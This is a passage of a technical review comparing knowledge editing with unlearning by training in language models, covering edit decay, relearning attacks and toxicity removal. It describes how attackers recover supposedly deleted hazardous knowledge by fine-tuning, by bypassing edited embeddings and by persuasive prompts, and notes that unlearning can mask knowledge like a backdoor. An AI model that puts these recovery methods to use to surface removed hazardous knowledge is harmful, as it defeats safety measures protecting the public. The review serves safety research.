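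Training on the deleted answer itself gives much weaker evidence of what an edit removed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret returned after three training steps when the edit was in the feed-forward block and after two when it was in the embeddings. The unedited model also took two steps to reach the same level of confidence, so the step counts are little help in judging what each edit removed. The paper has better evidence from a probe (a classifier applied to the model's internal states), which could still read the secret perfectly after an edit.

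Whether deleted knowledge returns also depends on the strength of the fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a long search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning gave the original model. An attacker who tried only one learning rate might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

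### How edits fare under ordinary fine-tuning

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) studied how fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose affects earlier edits. Across 254 configurations, the researchers wrote up to 10,000 new answers into models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then trained the models mainly on commonsense reasoning questions. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while LoRA freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

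The table shows the success rate of edits to zsRE facts, as a percentage.

| Model | Method | Edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 100 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 100 | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 10,000 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 84.3 | 46.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 10,000 | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
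| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |

Most edits decayed, and AlphaEdit's generally decayed more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, AlphaEdit lost 35 percentage points after LoRA fine-tuning and MEMIT lost 10. Full fine-tuning did the most harm on average. It destroyed most of the edits in Llama 2, but in GPT-J it did less harm than LoRA.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because AlphaEdit confines them to directions that other knowledge hardly uses, so the fine-tuning data would not correct drift in those directions. This does not explain what causes the drift. Plain gradient descent changes a matrix by a combination of the keys in the training text, so it should leave directions that those keys do not use unchanged. LoRA, however, passes every input through a small matrix that starts out random, which mixes used and unused directions.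 Changes in earlier layers can also alter the edited subject's key, so that the edit no longer matches it exactly.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that facts from the original training last longer during fine-tuning than edits do. It attributes the difference to the many phrasings from which a model originally learns a fact and the many layers that probably store it. An edit usually relies on one phrasing and changes a few layers.

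Someone who wants to undo an edit can fine-tune only the layers it changed. In Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, this lowered the edits' success rate on CounterFact from 100% to 57.8%. Training only the other layers lowered it to 60.3%, probably because the layers below an edit supply its key and those above use its output. Cheng and colleagues say both approaches remove more edits than training every layer, but their figures are doubtful. An earlier version of the paper gives 90.6% after training every layer of Llama 2, while the main results in the latest version give 56.9% for that model and 90.6% for GPT2-XL. Training only the edited layers therefore seems to remove about as many edits as training all of them. It also led to a lower average score on the new tasks, 65% instead of 81%, although much of that loss came from a single dataset.

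### A lost edit and a recovered fact

When an edit decays, the old answer does not necessarily return. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to say that Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". In another case, they changed the origin of an Indian television programme to Poland, and fine-tuning restored "India".

The success rates above don't distinguish between these outcomes. On zsRE, an edit counts as a failure whenever the model doesn't give the new answer, whatever it gives instead. On CounterFact, a failure means the old answer has become more probable than the new one, but both could still be unlikely.

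If fine-tuning weakens an edit that made the model say "I don't know", the old answer may return, because other layers may still support it. If the model produces nonsense instead, that matters little for a deletion. The edits in this study wrote new answers, so it does not show how often old answers return after a refusal weakens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how much old knowledge returned, and much of it came back even after deletion with PISCES.

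### A shared inhibitor

One explanation for such recoveries is that unlearning adds a mechanism that detects the unwanted subject and suppresses the answers. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call this a context-dependent inhibitor in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. If one inhibitor covers all the facts, training on any of them could switch it off for the rest, which would explain Deeb and Roger's results.

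Layered Unlearning is meant to create several inhibitors instead of one. It divides the facts into groups, here A, B and C, and works in stages.

1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while training the model to keep C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The inhibitor from stage 1 has to distinguish A from the other groups. Later training on C should leave that inhibitor in place, so A stays suppressed. But training on A should switch off the inhibitors from all three stages, because each covers A.

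Qian and colleagues tested this prediction on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, using RMU for unlearning at each stage. The table gives percentage accuracy on the tested group after an attack with either multiple-choice questions or plain text.

| Attack trains on | Test asks about | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
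| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |

The results fit the prediction well. Layering protected earlier groups when the model was trained on later ones, but gave later groups little or no protection when it was trained on earlier ones. This supports the idea of inhibitors only indirectly, because the evidence comes from the models' answers. In a toy transformer with only attention layers, moving the attention matrices from the layered model into one unlearned in the ordinary way carried over most of the protection, so inhibitors don't have to be in feed-forward layers.

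If the theory is right, Layered Unlearning blocks access to the facts in more ways but leaves them in the weights. The first row of the table is consistent with this. Accuracy on group A was 26% after the attack with questions, about what guessing would give, but 36% after the attack with plain text. A tester who had tried only the attack with questions would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

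Edits to individual facts might also pass Deeb and Roger's test without removing the knowledge. MEMIT calculates its change from each subject's key, so fine-tuning on some subjects could undo the edits for those subjects and leave the other edits intact. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test may miss facts that a method hides separately, for example in different layers.

### Knowledge left in the token embeddings

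Suslik and colleagues propose that facts return partly because most erasure methods change only the feed-forward layers, leaving information in the token embeddings. If the vector for "Hogwarts" still encodes a link to magic and schools, the model can relearn Harry Potter more easily. Their method, EMBER, subtracts the unwanted part of such vectors.

1. Factorise the embeddings. EMBER collects the tokens in 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 general ones. It then writes the embedding of each token t as a sum of shared directions:

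   eₜ = Σᵢ Yᵢ,ₜ zᵢ + εₜ

Here zᵢ is a direction, Yᵢ,ₜ is how strongly the token uses it, and εₜ is what the sum leaves out. At most 1% of the tokens may use any one direction, which encourages directions with a narrow meaning.

2. Choose the concept's directions. EMBER compares tokens that occur only in the concept's sentences with tokens that occur only in the general ones. It keeps a direction if the first group uses it more than twice as strongly on average. A language model then checks that the tokens using the direction fit the concept.

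3. Subtract them. If F is the set of chosen directions, each affected token's embedding becomes

   eₜ − δ Σᵢ∈F Yᵢ,ₜ zᵢ

   and everything else in the vector stays, including εₜ.

Suppose the token "wand" has a strength of 0.5 along a Harry Potter direction. Setting δ to 1 reduces that strength to 0, while setting it to 10 changes it to −4.5. Values above 1 therefore reverse the concept's direction instead of only removing it, as PISCES also does. Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200 and found that those above 1 often erased more.

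The full method combines EMBER with SNMF, which edits the feed-forward layers. SNMF finds groups of neurons that respond to the concept, then removes the direction they detect from the layer's keys and the direction they write from its values. Editing the keys alone tended to produce stronger unlearning than editing the values alone. The method edits both because editing only the keys leaves the stored values in the weights.

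They tested these methods on 18 concepts, including the eleven from the PISCES experiments, in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The relearning attack fine-tuned all the weights on paragraphs about the concept that did not directly answer the test questions. Accuracy had levelled off by the second pass through the paragraphs, at least on Gemma for RMU and for CRISP, the fine-tuning method based on autoencoder features. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts, on which random guessing would score 25%.

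| Method | Llama, after erasure | Llama, after relearning | Gemma, after erasure | Gemma, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 37 | 76 | 33 | 55 |
| RMU | 23 | 70 | 43 | 56 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27 | 52 | 29 | 42 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22 | 47 | 30 | 47 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29 | 35 | 38 | about 44 |

Unedited Llama scores 84%. After relearning, Llama had about a sixth of its original lead over guessing with the full method, compared with three-quarters with RMU and more with CRISP. The full method had no such advantage on Gemma, where CRISP with EMBER scored slightly lower after relearning.

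Both parts of the full method contributed to the result on Llama. In a repeat with five concepts and five random seeds, accuracy after relearning was 54% with SNMF alone, 53% with EMBER alone and 41% with both. EMBER changes at most 174 token embeddings per concept in Llama, so this is a large effect for a small edit. Adding random noise of a comparable size to the same embeddings had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the direction of the edit matters.

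EMBER may prevent the model from recognising the names that trigger recall in later layers, so these results do not show that the embeddings held the facts. When asked "Who is Hermione?", one edited Gemma model replied that "Who is" was a very general question, as if the name were missing. If the facts are still in the feed-forward layers, presenting the name another way might reach them. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that the edit would not cover tokens in other languages. The alternative token splits that Baser and colleagues used could also avoid the edited embeddings. Before the edit, Gemma uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output scores. EMBER edits only the input copy, so an attacker could replace it with the intact output copy.

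### What a low score proves

A low score after relearning may mean that the facts are gone. It may also mean that the attacker used the wrong format or learning rate, or that the method hid each fact separately. Training methods built to resist relearning can also keep scores low. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), for example, only 9 of 60 held-out answers came back after 1,000 training steps.

An edited model may fail to relearn deleted knowledge because the edit damaged its ability to learn, as may have happened with MEMIT on Gemma. Such damage does not always prevent recovery, since the heavily damaged RMU models still recovered deleted knowledge. A tester can check for this damage by teaching the edited and original models the same new, unrelated facts and comparing their progress.

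General damage probably does not explain the 35% on Llama. The full method lowered accuracy on related subjects from 92% to 76% and on MMLU from 65% to 60%. RMU did similar damage, lowering them to 78% and 62%, but accuracy on the deleted concepts still rose to 70% after relearning.

It is harder to say how much knowledge a score of 35% represents. A model never trained on a concept might also score above 25% after fine-tuning on the same paragraphs, because they would help it rule out some wrong options. Measuring this effect would require training a version of Llama without the concept and then giving it the same fine-tuning.

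## Comparison with unlearning by training

Developers who want to remove a hazardous subject usually train the finished model further instead of editing it fact by fact. They need text about the subject but no list of facts, and they choose a loss (the number that training reduces) that falls as the model forgets. Both approaches modify a finished model, whereas removable experts are parts of a network that a developer sets aside for certain knowledge during training.

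### How the training methods work

Ordinary training raises p(y | x), the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation y of a text x. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. It minimises

L = E_forget[log p(y | x)]

where E_forget is the average over the forget set. Nothing limits how far log p can fall. The push also gets stronger as the answer fades. For a one-token answer, the derivative of log p with respect to the answer's score before the softmax is 1 − p. That is 0.1 when the model gives the answer a probability of 90%, and 0.99 when the probability is down to 1%. Training therefore pushes hardest when there is almost nothing left to forget, and the model soon breaks.

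Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a number λ that sets how much retention counts:

L = E_forget[log p(y | x)] − λ E_retain[log p(y | x)]

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the forgetting down instead. Let ρ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is

L = (2/β) E_forget[log(1 + ρ^β)]

and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). With β = 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 once the answer is a ninth as likely as before. SimNPO is a simpler version that does without the original model.

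RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes the model's internal states rather than its output probabilities. Let h(t) be the residual stream at token t after a chosen layer, and h₀(t) the same state in the original model. RMU picks a random vector u, keeps it fixed, and minimises

L = E_forget‖h(t) − cu‖² + α E_retain‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where c sets the length of the target and α the weight of retention. On hazardous text, the later layers then receive much the same meaningless vector at every token. On other text, the state should stay as it was. RMU usually trains only the chosen layer and the two before it.

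The WMDP paper introduced both the WMDP benchmark and RMU, a method of unlearning by training, in 2024. Such a method trains the model on text about a hazardous subject, and WMDP then tests what the model still knows. The benchmark has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity alone.

### Editing and training on the same facts

The most direct comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who made models forget facts by editing them to refuse to answer. One of their two question sets covers real-world facts from the models' original training, and the models had to forget 40 of them. The other covers invented sales and employment contracts, which Li and colleagues taught the models by fine-tuning before making them forget 20 of the answers.

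The table shows results for Llama2-7B. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, so a good method scores low on facts to be forgotten and high on those to be kept. DPO here means training the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

| Method | Real facts, forgotten | Real facts, retained | Contracts, forgotten | Contracts, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
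| None | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On real facts, AlphaEdit removed more of the targeted knowledge than gradient difference did and preserved more of the rest. The removal was also more robust to rephrasing, which raised the score on forgotten facts to 0.14, compared with 0.42 for gradient difference. ROME and gradient ascent broke the model.

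Li and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit and WISE beat all the training methods on knowledge from original training, but their results for a second model, Mistral-7B, contradict this. Their combined score adds the retained score to 1 minus the forgotten score, so 2 is ideal and 1 could mean either a broken model or one that forgot nothing. On Mistral, gradient difference scores 1.52, AlphaEdit 1.40 and WISE 1.08. Even on Llama, AlphaEdit's lead over gradient difference depends on the number of facts, at 1.61 to 1.32 with 40 facts but only 1.636 to 1.596 with 80. ROME and MEMIT reach 1.622 and 1.632 on those 80 facts when groups of five questions share one refusal.

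Editing did worse on the contracts, where AlphaEdit kept only a quarter of the answers it should have retained. Li and colleagues suggest that models store fine-tuned knowledge differently. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts like these, which probably gives training methods an advantage they would not have on most of what a model knows. Gradient difference also benefited from training on a retain set. The editing methods do not train on one, although AlphaEdit's sample of general keys gives it some similar protection.

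The replies also differed in quality. When asked about a forgotten fact, the model trained with gradient difference went off topic and gave an author's birthplace, while the model edited with AlphaEdit produced stray words such as "times". The AlphaEdit replies were more sensible when the edit used refusals that the model had written for each question.

### Edits kept in a side memory

GRACE and WISE do not count as removal, regardless of their scores. GRACE keeps a list of internal states with a replacement output for each. When the state at one layer is close enough to a state on the list, the model uses the replacement. WISE copies a feed-forward matrix, edits the copy, and sends each prompt through either the copy or the original. Both methods leave the fact in the original weights, and anyone who has downloaded the model can discard GRACE's list or WISE's edited copy.

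Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, edit the main weights and try to erase the old output as well as write a new one. Let m = Wk be the layer's present output for an unwanted fact with key k. ROME adds a change to W, but ZeroUnlearn multiplies W by another matrix:

W' = DW, with mᵀD = 0

Under this condition, the edited layer's output has no component along the direction m, whatever the input. Among the matrices that satisfy it, ZeroUnlearn uses a formula, rather than training, to find one that maps the unwanted keys to a neutral output, such as that of the end-of-text marker, while keeping the outputs for a sample of 100,000 general entries close to their original values.

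In the earlier two-neuron example, the matrix that removes the direction m = (0.8, 0.6) has rows (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). ROME produced the same matrix when it blanked the target, but only because W and C were identity matrices. In general, ROME's formula limits which inputs an edit affects. ZeroUnlearn instead limits what the layer can output, so harmless text that relied on the direction m loses it too.

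Deleting n facts can remove n directions from every output, so the formula suits small numbers of facts. For larger numbers, Lin and colleagues offer a version that uses gradient descent. They report that both versions outperform existing methods and preserve general ability.

### What training changes inside the model

A training method can change every weight that stores a fact, but it may not need to. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, investigated this by undoing different parts of the change. They used gradient difference and DPO to unlearn ten well-known concepts from each of two 7-billion-parameter models. They then put back either the original value vectors, the original neuron activations or the original attention outputs, five layers at a time. Their measure is

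recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

where the error is the average squared difference from the original model's scores for the next token. A value of 1 means full recovery.

Restoring the value vectors recovered less than 0.001 in every layer, while restoring the activations in just the last two or three layers recovered at least 0.8. Restoring the attention outputs recovered at least 0.3 from the middle layers onward, and restoring them together with the activations recovered more than 0.9. Training had therefore left the value vectors almost unchanged but altered which of them the model used.

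The high scores are weaker evidence that the unlearned model still knew the answers. The restored activations came from the original model, which had largely computed the answer by its last layers, so restoring them partly supplied the answer. The experiment shows that the value vectors still produce the answer when the right neurons fire, but not that the unlearned model could make those neurons fire by itself.

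Shone and Dunlap avoided this problem with a test that uses only the unlearned model. They examined publicly released models trained with various methods to forget cybersecurity knowledge. According to 凤凰网, some of these models scored about 25% when choosing among the letters A to D, which looks like complete forgetting. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

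Some of this recovery could be good guessing. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose after a relearning attack, compared with 14% of the other questions. But guessing does not easily explain why Shone and Dunlap could restore some answers by returning a few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state.

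Shone and Dunlap describe two ways in which knowledge stayed hidden in the models. In some models, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that scrambles later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. RMU's loss directly rewards such a disturbance, since it trains the model to replace its internal state whenever the text looks hazardous. They compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger.

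In the other group, which includes models trained with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the model suppresses it just before the output. Much of the suppression comes from neurons that are active on all kinds of text, whose activations become 3 to 50 times as strong as before unlearning. This may help explain why these methods damage unrelated answers.

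The count of 14 probably understates how many models kept the knowledge. Models trained with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, ranked the right answer first on only 32% to 47% of the questions. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled a single shift that cybersecurity questions caused in the models' internal state, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%. So a model can still have the knowledge even if it scores low on the ranking test.

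### Persuading unlearned models to answer

An attacker who can only type prompts cannot reset neurons, but may still be able to recover unlearned knowledge. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the TOFU facts about 200 fictitious authors, then used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and the related method AltPO to make it forget two of those authors. Microsoft publicised the results in November 2026 in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*.

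The usual measure, forget quality, compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model that was never trained on those authors. SimNPO scored 0.999, where 1 is the best score. In the stress test, a second model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play or an appeal to academic research, and rewrote them when they failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and the prompt succeeded if the score was above 0.2.

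| Method | Forget quality | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

Some of the successes in these figures may be guesses. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the model correctly says that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model not trained on any information about him could guess that from his name. The study gives no attack results for such a model, so we can't tell how far 75% is above the rate expected from guessing. The threshold of 0.2 is also low. When a person checked ten replies, the automatic verdict was wrong for three, including two wrong answers that it had counted as leaks.

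The elaborate prompts may matter less than the headline result suggests. Direct questions succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, above the average for three of the four methods. Multiple-choice prompts were the least successful, at 45% to 70%. Plain questions translated into seven languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues used a different measure for these, counting words shared with the reference answer, which could miss correct replies worded differently.

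The study is best read as evidence against using forget quality to measure removal. Gupta and colleagues didn't test any edits, so it provides no evidence on whether edits would have done better.

### Training that avoids shared directions

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes current unlearning as failing after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger had found for three methods. Sondej and Yang propose that this happens because a model can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" either by losing the fact or by losing the more general knowledge of what a capital is or how such a sentence continues. They compared the weight changes involved and found that unlearning the French capital also made "Madrid" less likely as the Spanish capital, with an effect 84% as strong as the effect on "Paris".

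If unlearning mostly breaks such general knowledge, an attacker could repair it without the deleted facts by training on any text about the subject, since that text draws on the same general knowledge. This would also explain how fine-tuning on a handful of harmless examples could restore most of RMU's lost accuracy on WMDP. In Sondej and Yang's runs, forgetting that occurred before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1% survived a fine-tuning attack, but later forgetting usually did not.

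Their method, CIR, tries to leave the general part out. For each token, a training step changes a feed-forward matrix by the product of two vectors, the activations a entering the matrix and the gradient g at its output. CIR finds the principal components of each, which are the directions along which they vary most across the text, and removes them before calculating the change:

a' = a − Σᵢ (a · pᵢ) pᵢ

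Here a is the activation vector after subtracting its projection onto the average activation, and the pᵢ are the first 24 components. CIR treats the gradients the same way, with 36 components.

Sondej and Yang used CIR and Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that disrupts internal states, to unlearn WMDP facts from Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned the model for 100 passes over 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. The drop in accuracy that remained after fine-tuning was 80 times as large with CIR as with Circuit Breakers on biology, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity, even though they allowed Circuit Breakers to do 30 times as much damage to general text. Such ratios exaggerate a method's advantage when the other method's drop is close to zero. With a version of CIR that omitted training on the retain set, accuracy after fine-tuning was still 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity,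 well above the 25% expected from guessing.

A successor, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), weakens the common directions instead of deleting them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions in the activations on hazardous biology text also carried 36.4% of the variation on harmless text. They corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and even "the". Within the directions examined, an attacker's fine-tuning made 34% of its change in those 50, compared with 33% to 41% for existing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. The attacker's training therefore mostly misses RepSelect's changes.

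RepSelect gathers the weight gradient over the whole forget set and finds its 512 strongest directions vᵢ, with strengths λᵢ. It then rescales the activations:

a' = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a · vᵢ) vᵢ

where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 strengths. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size, and the weakest is unchanged. The gradients get the same treatment.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and one other method, on three models and five datasets. They stopped every method at the same small amount of damage to general text and tuned each one to resist fine-tuning on related material. After that fine-tuning, the remaining drop in the answers' probability was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best other method. Knowing how RepSelect worked did not help an attacker, and MMLU scores stayed within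 1% to 2% of the original. The results are impressive, but they come from the same small group that developed CIR and are again reported as ratios.

Unlearning by training can be mathematically close to editing. ROME multiplies its key by C⁻¹ so that directions common in ordinary text count for less. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant of RepSelect that makes the same correction by dividing each direction by its variance on the retain set. CIR's removal of the common directions resembles AlphaEdit's projection. In the two-neuron example with 4 and 1 on the diagonal of C, a plain gradient step that moves the target's output by 1 moves the output for the common key (1, 0) by 0.8. The corrected step moves the common key's output by 0.38, as ROME does. The methods differ mainly in what the developer supplies. RepSelect takes its keys from every token of the hazardous text, whereas ROME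 needs a named subject and a chosen answer.

### Which approach does better

For removing a short list of facts from a model's original training, editing is at least competitive with unlearning by training. AlphaEdit did better than the training methods on Llama 2 but worse than gradient difference on Mistral. Baser and colleagues rated AlphaEdit the most robust of six methods when text was split into tokens in alternative ways. For facts added by fine-tuning, gradient difference had a better combined score than every editing method on both Llama 2 and Mistral.

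Results for removing whole concepts conflict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit did more damage than RMU, but that PISCES resisted relearning better. Hong and colleagues compared MEMIT with five training methods on ten concepts per model and found that MEMIT changed unrelated answers less. However, they measured how similar the wording of answers stayed, not whether knowledge survived.

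For hazardous subjects, the evidence for training is stronger, largely because few researchers have tried other methods at that scale. Changing several sparse autoencoder features at once, a possible alternative, had side effects similar to or larger than RMU's, according to a summary published by MATS, a research training programme. RepSelect currently has the best results against relearning.

The side effects of unlearning by training may be larger than the usual benchmarks suggest. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to as many as 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer. This worst-case figure does not show how common such gaps are, but it means that RepSelect's steady MMLU score cannot rule them out.

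Nobody can yet say whether editing or training is better at removing hazardous knowledge. Feng and colleagues found that the results of unlearning tests vary greatly between tasks, so results from different papers cannot be compared directly. Shankar and colleagues add that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the method. The RepSelect experiments come closest, with equal limits on damage and an attacker who knows the method, but they compared RepSelect only with five training methods. Adding AlphaEdit or ZeroUnlearn would be simple for one of the five datasets, a list of facts about real people. For the biology text, someone would first have to decide which subjects to edit and what the model should say about each.

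## Removing behaviours instead of facts

An editing method needs a subject to edit, and a habit such as insulting people has none. A tester can also check for a deleted fact by looking for a short answer, whereas insults take many forms and can appear in almost any conversation. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that the usual methods for locating a model's behaviour were built for tasks with answers of a few tokens, so they don't apply directly to safe behaviour, which appears in open-ended text.

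A behaviour could still be roughly localised in a model if its many forms all depended on a few neurons. The best-known search for such neurons focused on toxic language, meaning insults, swearing and similar abuse.

### Value vectors that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They trained a probe to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones using the average residual stream in the last layer, and it was 94% accurate. They then searched every layer for value vectors that point in a similar direction to the probe's weights, and kept 128. One of these, in layer 19, promotes swear words, and another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

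They then gave the model preference training with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common way of making models better behaved. DPO uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, here a polite one and a toxic one. Let P₊ be the polite continuation's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and P₋ the same ratio for the toxic one. The loss is

L = −E[log σ(β log P₊ − β log P₋)]

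where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the polite continuation gains on the toxic one, by whatever means.

Training barely changed the weights, with every weight matrix keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic value vectors stayed the same, but their neurons fired less because small changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from those neurons' keys. Much of the shift came from neurons that were inactive on the prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero, so a small change to its value vector still alters the residual stream a little, and thousands of such changes together have a larger effect.

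The table gives toxicity scores from an automated tool on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

| Change to the model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe direction subtracted from the last layer's state | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| One toxic value vector subtracted from the last layer's state | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
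| DPO, then the keys of seven toxic neurons multiplied by ten | 0.458 | 23.3 |

The last row shows that DPO left the means of producing toxic text in place, but it is weaker evidence of how easily the behaviour returns. Lee and colleagues describe the multiplication as enlarging the region in which the neurons fire, but multiplying a key by ten does not change the sign of k · x. Ignoring constant terms, the neurons fire on the same text as before, but about ten times as strongly.

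The subtractions don't show that deleting the toxic neurons would work either, because they act on every token, whether or not the neurons fire there. Lee and colleagues leave open what changing only the toxic weights would do, which is the experiment a developer would most want to see.

The same techniques that suppress an unwanted behaviour can also remove a model's safety training.

### A direction that changes between layers

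Later work mostly refines this account. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained a separate toxicity probe at each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes' directions were moderately similar in neighbouring layers, but most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Directions were more similar among the late layers than among the early ones. Lee and colleagues had searched all of GPT-2 with a probe from its last layer. If the toxicity direction also varies between layers in GPT-2, that search would have missed toxic value vectors in earlier layers.

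The probes' weights were also spread over many dimensions, with none standing out. Atil and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that changing a single neuron could be enough.

They argue more generally that dangerous knowledge and toxic language need different unlearning objectives, because models represent the two differently. For knowledge, they modify RMU so that only the direction of the internal state matters and not its length:

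L = E_forget Σₜ [1 − cos(h(t), u)]

As in RMU, h(t) is the state at token t and u is a fixed random vector. This version also adjusts the retention weight during training, so the developer doesn't have to choose it.

For toxicity, they drop the random target. Let hᵢ be the state after layer i at the last token of a toxic text, and wᵢ the toxicity direction of that layer's probe. The objective is

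L = E_forget Σᵢ (hᵢ · wᵢ)²

which reaches zero when the state is at a right angle to the toxicity direction in every chosen layer. The main experiments used nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. When Atil and colleagues applied the knowledge objective to toxicity, toxicity fell by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for the nine-layer objective. In Llama, changing one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, and groups of three or more layers did better on average.

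Each method's score is the degree of forgetting multiplied by how far the model's MMLU accuracy stays above guessing. A perfect result would be 1.

| Model | Toxicity, no unlearning | Toxicity, RMU | Toxicity, nine layers | Knowledge, no unlearning | Knowledge, RMU | Knowledge, modified RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
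| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The toxicity objective beat RMU on all four models, but on three of them it was only 0.02 or 0.03 better than the untouched model. The modified RMU scored zero on Llama, most likely because the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

The case for separate objectives is plausible, but this comparison does not isolate the cause, because the toxicity objective also learned its directions from labelled examples of toxic text and acted on more of the model. Running it on dangerous knowledge, with directions that mark hazardous text, would show whether the objective has to match the function or is better for both. The scores also do not distinguish removal from suppression, since they come from the model's answers without any relearning attack.

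The objective trains the model to represent toxic text as if it were not toxic. This may also make the model worse at recognising abuse, which moderators and ordinary users want models to do.

### How DINM chooses and tunes a toxic layer

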